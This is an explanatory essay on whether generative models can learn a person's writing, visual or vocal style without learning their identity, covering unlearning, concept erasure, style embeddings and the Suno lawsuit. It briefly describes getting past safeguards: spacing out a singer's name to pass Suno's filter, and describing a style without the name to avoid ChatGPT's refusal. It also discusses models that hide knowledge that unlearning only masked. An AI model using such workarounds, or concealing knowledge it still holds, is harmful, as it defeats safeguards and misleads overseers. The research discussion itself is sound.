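# Can a Generative Model Learn a Person's Style Without Learning the Person?

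## What it would mean to know a style but not the person

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, pictures or sound after training on a very large number of examples, most of them made by people. A model that has trained on one person's columns, paintings or recordings can often produce new ones that an audience would take for that person's own. It may have learned the person's style, a link between that style and the person's name, and facts about the person's life. Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn the style without the rest, and about whether a developer can remove one person's identity from a finished model without affecting its general skills.

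Style here means the regularities in how a person writes, draws or speaks, as opposed to the content. Linguists call the language habits unique to one person an idiolect.

### The ChatGPT change of July 2026

Since July 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT has declined to copy a named author's exact style and offered the author's "broad qualities" instead. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026), the research outlet No Latency published an audit of five chatbots on 15 July, in which ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones. By 27 July, reporters at Ars Technica were getting refusals for Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway as well.

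It is hard to tell exactly which authors ChatGPT will refuse to imitate. The Next Web guesses that OpenAI moved the restriction from living authors to authors still in copyright. That fits the test in Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*, where ChatGPT refused a request for an Agatha Christie mystery because Christie's works "are still under copyright". It also fits *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, in which Keverenge (2026) got imitations of Christopher Marlowe and William Shakespeare without any trouble. But it doesn't explain the refusal to imitate Dickens, who died in 1870. Nor does it explain a test by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, where ChatGPT refused to imitate Stephen King but wrote an essay in the style of Tom Clancy, who died in 2013 and is still in copyright. OpenAI's published specification of how its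 models should behave had no rule about imitating authors' styles in text.

*Copyright win* (Hajdari, 2026) relays a test in which ChatGPT refused a request to imitate John Steinbeck, then wrote a 750-word story unprompted. It offered "stark naturalism, economic hardship, vivid rural landscapes, social inequality", and most of these are things Steinbeck wrote about. ChatGPT withheld his style but supplied much of his subject matter, which is close to the reverse of learning a style without the person.

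When Keverenge asked ChatGPT for the opening of the *Odyssey* in Stephen King's style, it declined to clone King but still listed his hallmarks: conversational narration, creeping dread and psychological tension. A model could hardly supply that list unless something in it still tied King's name to those habits. That tie is an example of the identity link, which is whatever in a model connects a style, face or voice to one particular individual or name. Hajdari adds that a user who describes an author's style without giving the name might still get the imitation. These reports don't establish whether OpenAI changed an instruction, a filter or the model itself. But in the July audit, Google's Gemini still complied outright, and Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied with caveats. The Next Web therefore attributes the refusals to policy rather than a lack of ability, which seems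 right.

### How a style gets into a model, and how people try to get it out

Ruth Pellow, an invented columnist, has written a weekly column for a regional newspaper for thirty years. She likes to follow four short sentences with one that runs for half a paragraph, she never uses a semicolon, and she addresses her readers as "you lot". Her photograph appears beside the column, and she reads each instalment aloud for the paper's podcast. She grew up in Hull, trained as a nurse, and has a brother she no longer speaks to.

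A language model could learn from Pellow's columns at two stages. In pretraining, a developer sets the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, by having it predict the next word over an enormous body of text, which may include the newspaper's archive. In fine-tuning, somebody continues the training on a much smaller chosen set, such as only Pellow's 1,500 columns. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune with relatively little computation. It leaves each large table of weights W unchanged and trains two thin tables, A and B, whose product is added to the original, so that the layer computes with W + BA. The thin tables form an adapter, which holds far fewer numbers than W and which the user can attach or detach. If everything the model has learned about Pellow and her style is in the adapter, detaching it removes that knowledge, but anything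 the model learned about her in pretraining remains in W.

Most picture generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, using the prompt to guide each step. In both text and picture models, every layer of the network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it on. Researchers can read these lists directly. A probe is a test, often a small classifier, of whether a piece of information can still be extracted from a representation, such as whether Pellow wrote a particular paragraph.

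Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. The forget set holds the examples the model should lose, and the retain set holds those on which its behavior should stay the same. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives a clean example with invented people. The forget set contains questions about the occupations of 256 people. The retain set contains questions about what 256 people studied at university, and half of these people are also in the forget set. The aim is to remove one fact about a person and keep another. Concept erasure is the related practice of changing a model, or a representation, so that nobody can produce or read out a particular concept. In image generation, the concept is often a celebrity. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) maps up to fifty names, including Adam Driver and Angelina Jolie, to the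 word "celebrity".

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue for a stricter definition of unlearning. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if the altered model has the same distribution as a model trained from scratch without the forget set, the data to be unlearned. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays under a stated tolerance.

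Strict unlearning may not let a developer keep a person's style while removing the person. Suppose the model learned Pellow's manner only from her columns, and she asks the developer to remove them. A model that never saw the columns couldn't write like her, so strict unlearning must remove the style too. A method designed to keep the style is doing something else, which Yoon and colleagues would call suppression or editing. Strict unlearning could even remove the style and keep the biography, because the model may still have the facts about Hull and nursing from a rival paper's profile of Pellow, which is not in F. "Learn the person" is also ambiguous in the same way as "forget Stephen King", which Yoon and colleagues point out could cover King's life, the books, quotations from them, or discussion of their adaptations.

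### Five tests

Learning a person can involve four abilities: recognising their work, producing similar work when given their name, reproducing their face or voice, and stating facts about their life. A model may have any of these without the others, so each needs its own test. A fifth test covers general skill, meaning any ability that does not depend on one person.

One can test recognition by giving the model a column that Pellow published after the model's training ended, with the byline removed, and asking who wrote it. An older column won't do, because the model may have memorised it together with her name. A column about her own street won't do either, because the content would identify her even without the style. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that the strongest current models often pass this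 kind of test for people who have published a lot.

A production test goes from the name to the text. The tester asks the model for 400 words on a bus strike in the style of Ruth Pellow, and judges who don't know the source compare the result with columns by human imitators. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a contest of this sort, in which writers with graduate training and three AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words emulating 50 authors. The judges need to score likeness separately from quality, because otherwise a polished column that doesn't sound like Pellow would do well. The test becomes much more informative if the tester adds a second request that describes the short sentences, the one long one and the missing semicolons but leaves out her name. If the result is as close to Pellow as the named version, her name adds nothing and the model can produce the style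 without it. If the named version is much closer, the gap is a rough measure of the identity link.

However, the model may not have learned Pellow at all. An interview the University of Michigan published about the same research distinguishes fine-tuning from in-context prompting, where the user puts instructions and a few examples into the prompt and the model imitates them with no new training. Somebody who pastes in three of Pellow's columns can get a fourth in her style from a model that was never trained on her writing, and doing so doesn't change the model's weights.

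Likeness means a model's recognisable reproduction of a person's face or voice. The standard test for faces is to prompt the model with the person's name and run an automatic face recogniser on the pictures. *UnHype* (2026), which uses LoRA adapters to erase 100 public figures from a diffusion model while keeping 100 others, does this with five templates such as "a photo of {name}". A low recognition score can mislead, because a method that produced an empty room for every celebrity would score perfectly on erasure. *TEA* (2026) therefore also counts how many pictures contain a face. For Pellow, removal would succeed if the model produced a photograph of a different woman at a desk.

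For voices, a speaker-verification program measures how closely synthetic speech matches a real recording. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) reports these similarity scores for F5-TTS, a speech model that copies a voice from a short sample. The score was 0.657 for ten speakers in the model's training data and 0.668 for ten speakers from another collection, whom it had never trained on. The recordings differ, so the small gap means little, but the model clearly didn't need to have learned a speaker during training to copy that person's voice. A sample from Pellow's podcast would be enough to copy Pellow's voice. Deleting training data couldn't prevent that, which is why Lee and colleagues intervene while the model is generating speech.

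Facts look like the easy case, and testers have learned to ask about them in several ways. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the three levels of question in RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge about real public figures: filling in a blank, answering directly, and answering a reworded question meant to catch a model that has only lost the usual phrasing. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a question in Spanish about the state where Stephen King was born. A tester might start with "Ruth Pellow trained as a ___" and then ask which columnist from Hull once worked on the wards. Pellow would most want the model to forget her quarrel with her brother, which it doesn't need to know to write like her.

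The model should also keep its general skill. It should still be able to write a decent column about a bus strike in no particular voice, and to imitate the newspaper's other columnists. A method can preserve one of these abilities while damaging the other. Lee and colleagues retrained F5-TTS with an existing technique, sample-guided unlearning, that was supposed to remove ten speakers. Similarity to those speakers fell from 0.657 to 0.106, but similarity to speakers who should have stayed also fell, from 0.678 to 0.290. Speech for the retained speakers was still clear, and a transcription program got 2.12% of the words wrong, compared with 1.95% before. A tester who checked only clarity would have missed that the model had lost most of its ability to copy anyone.

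Faces have the same problem. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) attributes it to a shared face prior, roughly what the model has learned about faces in general and uses to generate each individual face. The paper compares methods using FID, which measures how much two sets of images differ, so lower is better here. When an earlier method, AdaVD, erased Bruce Lee, the FID for pictures of Tom Cruise was 13.11. With the new method it was 5.89, so the pictures of Cruise still changed, but less.

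### Refusing, hiding and not knowing

All of these tests depend on the model's output, and a model can fail to give the correct answer for more than one reason. A model might be asked what Ruth Pellow, a former nurse, did before journalism. If it replies that it can't discuss private individuals, it is refusing. If it answers that she was a teacher although its internal representations still encode that she was a nurse, it is hiding. If it answers that she was a teacher because it has no information about her earlier job, it doesn't know. Only not knowing would satisfy someone who wanted the person out of the model, and it can produce the same output as hiding.

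Refusing is the easiest to catch, because the tester can make the model choose between nurse, teacher, clerk and cook. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) trains models with one component that weakens the knowledge and another that teaches the refusal. Without the knowledge component, the models still refused strongly but did worse at forgetting when the questions forced a choice. ChatGPT's refusal in the Stephen King case is another example, since it came with a list of King's hallmarks.

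Detecting hidden information about a person requires examining the model's internal representations. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains that the final stage of a language model, which turns representations into words, can become insensitive to a fact that earlier layers still encode. Training that targets only the output can therefore remove nearly all trace of the fact from the output while leaving a much stronger trace inside the model.

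Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tried to measure the distinction. They took a model's internal representations of a question that names its subject and of the same question with the identity removed, then subtracted one from the other. The result is roughly what the name contributes. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. The known subject was Harry Potter, and the unknown subjects were authors invented for the TOFU benchmark. All ten models in the study answered every question about the invented authors wrongly, and in all ten the differences scattered more for those authors than for Harry Potter.

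The result is neat, with two reservations. Peleg and colleagues picked, for each measure, the layer that separated the two groups best, which makes the effect look larger. They also used the widest contrast available by comparing Harry Potter with an unknown name. Pellow, with some thousands of readers and a modest trace online, would fall in between, as would most people who might ask a developer to remove them. Forgetting also has degrees. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a middle level between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting, where the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable.

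Style is harder to test for than factual knowledge, which a tester can measure by counting correct answers. A model can keep a person's writing habits after it stops responding to their name, and Yoon and colleagues list persistent stylistic habits among the things that blocked answers fail to reveal. For example, a model might refuse every request that names Ruth Pellow and fail every question about her, but still have her habit of calling readers "you lot".

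### Four views and what divides them

On one view, style and identity are different factors that a network can encode in separate parts of a representation, which is called disentanglement. A user could then generate sentences in Pellow's style without the model reproducing her identity. On a second view, this is impossible for any style learned in enough detail, because only Pellow has her full set of habits, and so they identify her. A similar idea appears in musicians' lawsuits over identity. Other researchers accept that models learn the style and the person together, but hold that a developer can remove the person afterwards. Their critics answer that this is too late, and that the developer must keep the two separate during training.

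Four questions divide them:

- Does a model that can write in a style know whose style it is? If it always does, separate representations are of little practical use.
- Does training on a style carry the identity with it, even when the training data contain no name?
- Is identity stored apart from skill inside the network? Both separation and clean removal need something like a yes.
- Does removal last, and what else does it remove? A person who comes back after a little further training was never really gone, and a model that has lost Pellow along with every other columnist has paid too much.

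## The view that style and identity can be represented separately

A ghostwriter who had read enough of Ruth Pellow's columns could write another one without knowing that she has a brother. Researchers who work on disentanglement want a similar separation in a network's internal representation. They treat a text or picture as the product of several factors of variation, such as its subject and the author's phrasing. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, note that the field has no agreed formal definition of disentanglement, but the usual idea is that changing one factor should change only one part of the representation. If a model kept Pellow's style in one part and everything else about her in another, a developer could keep the style and discard the rest.

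The case for this view is mostly practical. Researchers have built representations of style that depend only weakly on topic, and have used them to make a generator write like people whose names it never received. However, most of this work separates style from content, and separating style from the person is much harder.

### Training a style embedding

A style embedding is a representation trained so that texts in the same style lie close together. Large collections of texts labelled by style are rare, but texts labelled by account are plentiful online, so researchers use authorship as a stand-in for style. They treat posts by the same person as the same style and posts by different people as different styles.

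Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, trained embeddings like this on posts from 100 Reddit communities. In their best version, each training example contains three posts: an anchor a, another post p by the same author, and a post n by somebody else. The network f turns each post into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

L = max(0, d(f(a), f(p)) − d(f(a), f(n)) + m)

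Here d is the distance between two lists and m is a margin, which was 0.5 in the main comparison. Suppose the anchor is a column by Pellow, and its distance is 0.4 from another of her columns and 0.6 from a rival's. The loss is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.3, so training pulls Pellow's two columns together and pushes the rival's away. The loss reaches zero once the rival's column is at least 0.5 farther from the anchor than Pellow's other column is. Across 210,000 of these triples, the network has to learn whatever regularly distinguishes one person from another.

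Topic often distinguishes one person from another. If Pellow writes about Hull and her rival writes about cricket, the network can get a low loss from place names alone. To reduce this problem, Wegmann and colleagues took n from the same conversation as a, so that both posts were about roughly the same topic. For comparison, they trained other versions where n came from the same community or from anywhere in the collection.

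Given an anchor and two other posts, the version trained with n from anywhere found the one by the same author 77% of the time when the wrong answer was a random post, but only 59% of the time when it came from the same conversation. Guessing gets 50%, so about two thirds of that version's advantage over guessing came from topic. The version trained on same-conversation posts scored 70% when the wrong answer was random, which is lower than the first version's score, but it still scored 68% when the wrong answer came from the same conversation.

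A harder test, which Wegmann and colleagues call STEL-or-Content, compares an anchor sentence with two candidates. One has the anchor's style but different content, and the other has the anchor's content but a different style. The embedding passes if it places the same-style sentence closer to the anchor. RoBERTa, the general language model they started from, passed 5% of the time. Training it to tell an author's posts from other people's raised this to 24% when the other people's posts came from anywhere, and to 42% when they came from the same conversation.

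That is a big improvement, but 42% is still worse than guessing, because even the best embedding placed the sentence with shared content closer more often than the one with shared style. The test is severe, though, since a paraphrase shares many words with the original. The gains were also uneven. The best version reached 69% on formal versus informal writing but only 4% on whether the writer uses contractions. Matching the conversation also doesn't remove all content. As Wegmann and colleagues point out, a post that mentions "my husband" and one that mentions "my wife" probably have different authors, whatever their style.

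Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, went further and had GPT-4 write the training sentences. They chose 40 features of style, such as contractions, formal tone, long words and the active voice. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of sentences that say nearly the same thing, one with the feature and one with less of it or none. One pair describes somebody adoring a designer handbag, first in the active voice and then in the passive. In a training triple, the active handbag sentence could be the anchor, an active sentence about tropical diseases could be p, and the passive handbag sentence could be n. The loss is the same as before with a smaller margin, but relying on topic now increases it, because the two handbag sentences have to move apart.

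On STEL-or-Content, the version trained only on these synthetic sentences averaged 31% over five features, compared with 22% for Wegmann and colleagues' embedding. (This average counts every feature equally, which is why their score is 22% here and not the earlier 42%.) When Patel and colleagues retrained their version without examples of the five tested features or similar ones, its score fell to 18%. Since untrained RoBERTa gets 5%, about half the improvement carried over to features the embedding had never trained on.

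This matters for an individual because Pellow's habits don't come from a list of forty. The list does include language aimed at the audience, which loosely covers "you lot". But the training examples are single sentences, so they can't capture her habit of following four short sentences with one very long one.

Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *IDIOLEX*, replaced the yes-or-no question of authorship with a ranking. They collected Spanish and Arabic comments from regional Reddit communities and gave each pair of sentences a score r: 3 if both came from the same comment, 2 if they came from different comments by the same author, 1 if they shared only a dialect community, and 0 otherwise. Training pushes sentences with a higher r closer to an anchor sentence. For an anchor and two other sentences i and j, the loss is max(0, −(rᵢ − rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ) + λ), where s is the similarity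 between each sentence's embedding and the anchor's, and λ is a margin that grows during training. In a second stage, the network also learns to predict grammatical features that GPT-5 mini had marked in part of the data. These features came from textbooks on Spanish and Arabic dialects.

The resulting similarity scores are only weakly related to meaning. Kantharuban and colleagues compared them with scores from a separate embedding trained on meaning, and found a correlation of 0.09 for Spanish and 0.19 for Arabic. A linear relationship would therefore account for under 1% of the variation in Spanish and about 4% in Arabic. They also tested the Arabic version on translations of the same sentences into the dialects of 25 cities. Sentences from the same country were the most similar, followed by those from the same region and then those from different regions. Because the translations had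 the same meaning, only their form could have produced this order.

Kantharuban and colleagues don't claim to separate style from meaning completely. They note that some features of style depend on meaning. For example, a double negative can only appear in a sentence that denies something. But a correlation of 0.09 is low, especially since the training gave its top score to sentences from the same comment, which are usually about the same thing. IDIOLEX is probably the best evidence that a style embedding can be nearly independent of what a text is about.

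Results like these are hard to compare because each group chose its own tests. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) evaluated 40 models on a common benchmark with 96 datasets in seven languages. The tasks include finding other texts by the same author, grouping texts by style, and matching sentences by style when a decoy shares their topic. The best style embedding scored 50.8 out of 100 overall. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored only 34.7 despite ranking in the top five on the standard benchmark for general text embeddings, so embeddings trained on meaning don't necessarily capture style well.

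However, DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with no special training on style or authorship, scored 48.7, so ordinary pretraining already encodes a good deal of style. Also, no embedding was best on every test. Those that kept some information about content were best at finding authors in ordinary collections, where people tend to stick to their subjects, while those trained to ignore content were best when the test removed topic clues.

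### Writing from the embedding

An embedding only compares texts. For the view to be useful, a generator has to be able to write from the style part alone.

Khan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Text in Arbitrary Writing Styles*, built a system that can rewrite a text in almost anyone's style from a few hundred words of their writing. It first computes a style vector from the sample. Then it blanks out two tokens (words or pieces of words) of the text at a time and has a second model fill the gap. It scores each new version on four things:

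- how fluent it is, according to a language model adjusted towards the target style
- how close its style vector is to the target
- how close its meaning is to the original
- how few changes it makes.

The system accepts or rejects each change at random, with odds that favour better scores, and outputs the best version it found. Khan and colleagues got better results when they forbade changes to nouns, reasoning that nouns mostly carry content.

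This method beat GPT-4 prompted with samples of the author's writing, although GPT-4 is now several generations old. When Khan and colleagues set the target partway between two people's style vectors, the output used capitals and punctuation at in-between rates. It would be hard to get that result from a system that had only stored separate individuals. The method can also disguise an author by moving a text away from their style while keeping its meaning.

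The generator never needs the person's name. It could rewrite a council press release in Pellow's style from three of her columns, without the bylines or any information about Hull or nursing. If the question is whether a system can use a style without the name and biography, the answer is fairly clearly yes.

*Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026) uses a decoder to turn a style vector into a written instruction, which a language model then follows. This method imitated human authors better than showing the language model their text directly. For Pellow, the instruction might ask for several short sentences, then a very long one, with no semicolons. That is the same as the nameless request in the production test, except that the decoder wrote the description.

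Kantharuban and colleagues instead used their embedding during fine-tuning, adding a term to the training loss that rewards a language model when its internal representation of an answer can be mapped onto the IDIOLEX embedding of the correct answer. For Moroccan Arabic, one model scored 0.54 for dialect with this method and 0.49 with ordinary fine-tuning, and its translations also improved slightly. But millions of people share a dialect, so separating it from any one speaker is much easier than separating the style of Pellow's columns from Pellow.

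### Subjects and styles in pictures

In image generation, researchers usually separate style from subject, or what the picture shows. *UnZipLoRA* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this from a single image, such as a microscope drawn in an unusual illustration technique. It trains two LoRA adapters at once, one for the subject and one for the style.

The difficulty is that the training image always shows both. If both adapters receive the full prompt, which names the microscope and the drawing technique, each of them can learn the whole picture. Liu and colleagues therefore use three prompts. The original model gets the full prompt x, the subject adapter gets only the words for the subject, x_c, and the style adapter gets only the words for the style, x_s. In the layers where the prompt enters the picture model, the three results are added together:

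W₀ᵀx + ΔW_sᵀx_s + ΔW_cᵀx_c

W₀ stands for the original weights, and ΔW_s and ΔW_c are the changes the two adapters make to them. The loss still compares one generated picture with one original, but each adapter now responds only to its own words.

Separate prompts don't guarantee that the adapters will work together afterwards. In most of the network, Liu and colleagues therefore limit each adapter to about 30% of the columns in each table of weights, and add a penalty when both adapters use the same columns. The limit doesn't apply to some blocks that they reserve mainly for the subject or mainly for the style.

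After training, a user can attach either adapter alone, add the two together, or combine the subject from one image with the style from another. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 40 images, and participants in a user study strongly preferred its results to those of three earlier methods. One of these, Inspiration Tree, learns new "words" for the prompt instead of new weights. Liu and colleagues say that learned words by themselves tend to produce generic versions of a subject or style and miss its finer details.

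These are good results, but they separate a style from the subject of an image, not from the artist whose style it is. Given a painted portrait of Ruth Pellow, the subject adapter would learn Pellow's face, and the style adapter would learn the painter's brushwork. Detaching the subject adapter would remove what it had learned of Pellow's likeness, but would not separate the brushwork from the painter, who might be the person asking for removal. The method also describes styles in two or three general words, such as "watercolor painting", so it does not address a style that belongs to one named artist.

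The picture methods can therefore separate Pellow's face from the style of a picture, as this view promises. They offer less for her columns, because she is the writer whose style is being learned and often the subject as well.

Developers of synthetic speech have to separate the words, the speaker's voice, and the prosody (rhythm, stress and melody). Khan and colleagues compare their style vectors to the speaker vectors that some speech systems use to control how the output sounds. Speaker vectors are designed to represent identity, so a developer who wanted Pellow's delivery without her voice would need to take the prosody from her podcast and the speaker vector from somebody else. But if she always slows down just before a joke, that habit is part of her prosody, and regular listeners might still recognise her by it in another person's voice.

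### What the training pairs can and can't separate

All of these methods give the network some help, in the form of author labels, paraphrases or separate prompts. Locatello and colleagues proved that some kind of help is necessary in unsupervised learning, where the network is trained only on the finished texts or pictures, without labels.

Suppose that two or more independent factors, z₁ to z_d, generate the data, so that their joint density is p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). According to the theorem, infinitely many one-to-one functions f leave the distribution of these factors unchanged but make every output depend on every input, in the sense that the derivative ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ is non-zero almost everywhere for all i and j. Texts generated from z and texts generated from f(z) would therefore have the same distribution. A network trained only on the texts can't determine which set of factors generated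 them, and a representation that is disentangled for one set is entangled for the other.

For example, suppose s measures how short a columnist's sentences are, t measures how local the topics are, and the two follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then u = (s + t)/√2 and v = (s − t)/√2 also follow independent bell curves with the same mean and standard deviation. A network trained on unlabelled columns could learn u and v instead of s and t, because both pairs fit the data equally well. A change in sentence length would then alter both u and v, so deleting either one would remove information about both style and topic.

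Locatello and colleagues also tested this in practice by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. The models were small and the images simple, so the experiments may be weak evidence about a modern generator. However, the theorem applies at any scale, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

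The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that a method can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) names explicit labels, implicit supervision, and assumptions built into the method as things that could make separation possible. Paired examples are a kind of implicit supervision. In the example above, the network could be given pairs of columns that share s and differ in t. If it represents the columns by s and t, one number stays the same within every pair, whereas if it uses u and v, both numbers change. The pairs therefore rule out the mixture, as long as somebody has chosen them so that style stays fixed while topic varies.

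This is a good reply to the theorem, and it explains why StyleDistance's paraphrases help. It also shows where the view is weakest. Pairs can only separate things that vary independently within them, and the most popular way to train a style embedding uses pairs by the same author. In two columns by Ruth Pellow, the style is roughly the same, but so are the author's home town, native language and identity. Nothing in such a pair trains the network to separate her style from the rest. Matching the topic doesn't help, because it only prevents the network from using topic to tell people apart.

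Wegmann and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their embedding might learn individual variation, though they expected that training on thousands of authors would also teach it habits shared by whole groups. In *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style* (2026), Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues say more directly that training on authorship implicitly defines style as the idiosyncrasies of the writers in the collection. They also found that several embeddings trained to recognise authors grouped English-language essays by the writer's native language, although native language was not labelled in the training. So a vector meant to hold only style can also reveal a fact about the person.

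The way researchers score these systems points in the same direction. Man, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, use one encoder for style and a separate one for content, and train a generator to rebuild each document from the two. This is about as explicit as separation gets. But the style encoder first trains on 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors, with this loss for each document i and each other document j by the same author:

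−log [exp(rᵢ · rⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(rᵢ · rₖ/τ)]

Each r is a document's style vector, scaled to length 1, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near vectors from far ones. The loss is low when one author's documents are closer to each other than to other authors' documents. Man and colleagues measure success by how high the true author ranks in a list of candidates. Their score, the average of one divided by that rank, rose from 94.0 to 97.0 out of 100 on Amazon reviews when they added the separate encoders, so removing content from the style vector made it better at identifying people.

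IDIOLEX shows the same thing on a smaller scale. A simple classifier on top of its embedding, which had so little to do with meaning, identified the author of a single Spanish sentence 31% of the time, compared with 28% for a fine-tuned version of a standard language model. The benchmark's test texts come from a different domain than its training texts.

The synthetic version of StyleDistance is a useful exception because its own style training used no author labels. If style can be learned separately from the person, this version's results should show it. The STEB results allow a comparison with three embeddings that were trained with author labels, including CISR, Wegmann and colleagues' 2022 embedding, and LUAR-CRUD, which was built to recognise authors. All scores are out of 100.

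| Embedding | What it trained on | Recognising individual styles | Same author or not, without topic clues | Choosing style over content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD | Author labels | 77.0 | 61.2 | 10.6 |
| CISR | Author labels, with same-conversation posts | 58.7 | 65.6 | 32.3 |
| StyleDistance | Half author labels, half synthetic sentences | 60.0 | 62.2 | 44.2 |
| StyleDistance, synthetic only | Synthetic sentences | 45.3 | 52.6 | 46.1 |

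The last column somewhat overstates StyleDistance's performance, because its training data overlapped with two of the eleven datasets behind that column. Without the overlap, its lead over CISR shrinks to about two points. The fourth column is more informative. Guessing would score 50 there, and the embedding that never trained on authors scores 52.6. That embedding does encode style, since it scored 70.9 on a separate set of tests for linguistic features, but it can't reliably tell one person's style from another's.

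An embedding that barely distinguishes Pellow's columns from a rival's might protect her, but it can't steer a generator towards her style. More features and longer examples would presumably help it capture her style, but they would also make her easier to recognise.

One could try to train a network to separate style from identity using pairs of texts that share a style but not an author, such as a column by Pellow and a very good imitation. The loss would remove from the embedding whatever distinguishes Pellow from her imitators, so any habit of hers that they missed would be lost from its representation of her style. If they missed nothing, the embedding would still contain everything in her writing that a reader could recognise her by.

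## The view that a detailed style is itself an identifier

A regular reader who recognises one of Ruth Pellow's columns without the byline has identified her by her style alone. If a model can write columns that the same reader would take for hers, it has learned something that identifies her, even if her name never appeared in its training data. Forensic linguists also use writing habits to work out who wrote an anonymous text. In 2026, musicians made a related argument in court about their sound.

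The mathematical core of the argument is hard to dispute. A representation with no information about a person can't contain the habits that distinguish that person from others, so a model that must hold no information about Pellow can keep very little of her style. It can keep quite a lot if the requirement is only that nobody could identify her.

### Idiolect as evidence

According to the summary of the field in *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), forensic linguists think an idiolect includes a writer's choice of words, sentence structure and way of organising a discussion, and that it persists over time.

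Programs could identify authors from habits like these well before modern language models. Wang (2023) reports in *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* that a method with several hundred hand-chosen features could pick the right author from 50 candidates over 90% of the time, given several thousand words of text. With 100,000 candidates, the success rate was still above 20%, compared with 0.001% for random guessing.

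Wang also gives a small demonstration in which a company wants to know which employee posted an anonymous review. Wang took about 6,500 words from each of 17 writers, held back one sample as the review, and trained a simple classifier on how often each person used function words such as "is" and "that". The classifier ranked the true author first with a probability of 0.18, about three times that of a random guess. Wang then used a program to translate the sample into German and back into English. This barely changed the meaning, but the true author fell to third place. The demonstration covers only one text, and a probability of 0.18 would give the company a lead rather than proof. But function words have almost no content, so the classifier was probably using style.

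Identification like this needs enough text, which is why the view applies to a *detailed* style. Wang's conditions are several thousand words from each candidate, usually several hundred in the disputed text, a similar genre, a single author and no heavy editing. Pellow's 1,500 columns would easily meet them, while a text message from her wouldn't. (The strongest current models can often manage with less.)

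### What the musicians allege against Suno

Suno sells a program that generates songs from text prompts. On 31 August 2026, the songwriters Jason Isbell and David Lowery, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle sued the company in Boston. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), they allege that Suno made musicians' names work as a "retrieval key" for their identities. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* describes one of their examples, a song called "Paper Bell". The plaintiffs generated it by typing only "jason isbell", and they heard Isbell's clear vocals and country twang in it.

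The musicians argue that Suno created an identity link by pairing recordings with performers' names during training, and that it could have used descriptions of the sound instead. They also claim that the model's weights hold a performer's persona, "the qualities that make a listener say 'that is Jason Isbell.'" Leaving out the names would fix the first problem but not the second, because those qualities are in the sound. Only the second claim treats a detailed style as an identifier. The musicians apply it to instrumentalists and composers as well as singers, so it doesn't depend on a recognisable voice.

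Their examples support the claim about names better than the claim about persona. When they typed "Lonnie Rashid Lynn", the legal name of the rapper Common, they got reflective hip-hop with soul samples in the background. You couldn't easily guess that style from the name, so something in Suno's system probably links it to the musician. The gentle ukulele music they got for Israel Kamakawiwo'ole is weaker evidence, since a system could guess it from a Hawaiian name. When they typed Michael Jackson's name with spaces between the letters to get past Suno's filter, the lyrics mentioned a glove and the moonwalk, which are details about the performer rather than features of the music.

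To support the claim about persona, someone would have to play the songs, without naming the musicians, to people who know their records and ask who they hear. The plaintiffs write that one song evokes the timbre and phrasing of the blues guitarist Buddy Guy, but they knew which name had produced it. Many of Suno's own descriptions, such as "Blues-rock with a swampy mid-tempo shuffle" for Guy Forsyth, would also fit hundreds of musicians. The tutorials that the plaintiffs cite may be stronger evidence, because they teach users to get a particular act's sound by describing it without the name. If they work, the description alone identifies the act.

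Suno denies using artists' names as a category in its training data. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that Suno's current models turn a name into a general description of musical characteristics. In an example from the complaint, Suno replaced "taylor swift" with "Pop", "Country", "Country Pop" and "Synth-Pop". The plaintiffs argue, correctly, that this shows the system recognised Taylor Swift. But the system could have matched her name against a simple list outside the model, and the plaintiffs concede that they can't tell from public information exactly how Suno trains its models.

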